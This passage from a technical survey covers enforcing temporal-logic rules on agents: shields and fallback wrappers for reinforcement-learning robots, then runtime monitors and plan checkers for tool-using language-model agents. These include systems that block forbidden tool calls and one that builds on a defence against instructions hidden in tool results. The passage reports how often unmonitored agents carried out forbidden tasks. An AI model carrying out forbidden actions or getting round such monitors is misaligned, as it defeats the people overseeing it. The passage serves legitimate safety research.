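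If the robot can also step back, it can alternate between two cells without ever waiting, so instead of counting waits, the program has to count the steps since the robot last reached a new closest distance to the loop. Once the program takes control, it has to keep it until the robot reaches the loop. This rule doesn't help at the junction, where the network may choose the shortcut before there is anything to count. The designer has to block the shortcut in advance, which requires knowing that it can lead to the stuck state.

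### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. A safety shield uses a model to find the states from which the agent can still avoid every violation. It blocks actions that might lead outside this set and permits all others. A rule this simple cannot enforce liveness, because the agent can always wait one more step without harm and fails only if it keeps waiting forever.

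Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, describe a shield for all ω-regular properties. It works with a finite graph of possible transitions and sorts the critical actions into three types:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take, such as the shortcut at the junction.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often, such as those that let the pendulum fall when the formula is FG up.
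- Live groups. If the agent keeps returning to states where it could take an action from the group, it must keep taking one. Advancing from a given corridor cell is an example.

The shield sets the network's probabilities for unsafe actions to 0 and lowers those for co-live actions each time the agent takes them. For a live group, it counts the visits since the agent last took one of the group's actions and adds γ times this count to the probabilities of those actions. Here γ is the strength of enforcement, not a discount factor. The shield then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any that are at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

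Suppose the network always chooses to wait, γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After ten waits in a row, the robot advances with probability one half. After 190 waits, the probability of waiting falls to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to advance. This also works if the robot can step back, as long as each cell has its own live group. If the robot stayed in the corridor forever, it would return to some cell infinitely often, so it would also advance from that cell infinitely often. It would then visit the next cell infinitely often and advance from there too, and so on until it reached the loop.

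Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent satisfies the formula if it starts in a state from which this is possible. One version treats chance as an opponent and guarantees success on every run. The other guarantees success with probability 1 and is the right choice for the unreliable door. Both versions need a correct graph but not the transition probabilities. If the graph leaves out the possibility that the robot falls when it cuts the corner, the shield lets the robot cut the corner.

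Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids, using an agent trained to collect reward without regard to the formula, which required visiting a certain region infinitely often. They compared the shield with adding random actions, which also satisfies the formula with probability 1 on these grids. At similar average rewards over 100,000 steps, the shielded agent visited the region much more often than the agent with random actions. A higher γ increased the visits further but reduced the reward.

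### A fallback for continuous states

With continuous states, there may be no finite graph to build a shield from. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, instead assume that a designer already has a controller that brings the system to a goal region and keeps it there, though perhaps inefficiently. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines this fallback with a trained network and the network's value estimates:

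1. Store the value estimate of the starting state.
2. Let the network act if the current estimate exceeds the stored one by at least a fixed amount ν, and store the new estimate.
3. Otherwise, let the network act with a probability that shrinks over time, and let the fallback act the rest of the time.
4. Always use the fallback inside the goal region.

The value estimates need an upper limit but do not have to be accurate. Since each stored estimate is at least ν higher than the last, step 2 can let the network act only finitely often. The probabilities in step 3 have a finite sum, so with probability 1 step 3 also lets the network act only finitely often. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, states that there is a finite time after which only the fallback acts. So the combined controller approaches the goal region with at least the probability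 guaranteed for the fallback.

The theorem requires that guarantee to hold from every state. No controller can free the robot once it is stuck, so the theorem does not apply to a robot that may still take the shortcut.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. These are the results for swinging up a pendulum, with 100 trials of 200 steps for each entry:

| Controller | Goal reached, weak network | Goal reached, strong network | Average return, strong network |
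|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 77% | −341 |
| Wrapper with little trust in the network | 100% | 100% | −203 |
| Wrapper with almost complete trust | 2% | 84% | −306 |
| Fallback alone | 100% | 100% | −373 |

With a strong network and little trust, the wrapper did better than either of its parts. The theorem also covers the wrapper with almost complete trust, but with the weak network that version reached the goal in only 2% of trials. The trials lasted 200 steps, and its settings let the network act at random about 1,900 times on average before the fallback takes over for good. The guarantee sets no deadline that a user could rely on in practice.

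For a task like GF station, a single use of the wrapper would eventually hand control from the network to the fallback forever. Restarting the procedure after each visit would avoid this. If the fallback reaches the station with probability 1 from every state, each restart leads to another visit with probability 1, so the robot satisfies GF station.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Some language-model agents act by calling tools, for example to search a database or issue a refund. Several groups now write rules for such agents in temporal logic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), defines the counterparts of the robot's states and labels most explicitly:

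| Robot | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|
| State | The history of calls and results, stored facts such as the caller's identity, and counters |
| Time step | One action by the agent, such as a tool call |
| Label | The result of a fixed test, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42" |
| Transition model | None; the program checks only the actions that occur |

Most of these rules are safety properties. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is generating it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On customer-service tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed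 in compliance with the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Compliance here means that the rules hold after every step, so it cannot include a requirement that the agent may fulfil later.

Xiao and colleagues do allow such requirements. Their system, ContrAgent, uses a version of LTL for finite runs, in which "eventually" means "before the session ends". A rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation stays pending until the agent sends one. If the rule is still pending when the session is about to end, the program reminds the agent, and it records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation. This is bounded response, with the end of the session as the deadline. It is not a substitute for recurrence, because on a finite run GF a and FG a both mean that a holds at the last step.

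The main live test of ContrAgent concerned forbidden actions, so it is evidence about safety. In seven customer-service domains, the system raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent did not carry out from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the prompt instead gave 94% on forbidden tasks and 64% on permitted ones. With a weaker model, the prompt's score on forbidden tasks fell to 45%. ContrAgent's stayed at 98% because its checks don't depend on the model, but its success on permitted tasks fell to 68%.

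*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) likewise checks "eventually" rules only after a run ends. It blocks calls that break other rules. This improved compliance for five of seven models when the agent received a warning and could continue. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of the seven. Elkoussy and Perez also fine-tuned a small model with a reward that included the share of rules satisfied, weighted by importance. On procedures it had not trained on, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. An "eventually" rule can therefore influence the agent through training, but no theorem guarantees that the trained model will follow it.

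Explicit time limits let a monitor detect a missing response during the run, but they can also cause false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor for a temporal logic with time limits. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), generic obligations in that study triggered on 29.3% of harmless runs.

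*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks liveness before the agent acts. It extends CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In CaMeL, a language model first writes its whole plan as a restricted Python program. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite transition system whose states are points in the program and whose labels record tool calls and the origins of data. A model checker then tests formulas such as "on every path, an open ticket is eventually closed". If the check fails, the language model receives the path that violates the formula and revises the plan.

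This check covers liveness without a deadline, but only for the plan. It can show that every path includes a call to close the ticket, but not that the ticketing service will carry out the call. Loops are also difficult to check because the transition system allows either another round or an exit after each round. Unless the checker excludes endless repetition, a plan with a loop can fail a termination check even if the real loop always ends.
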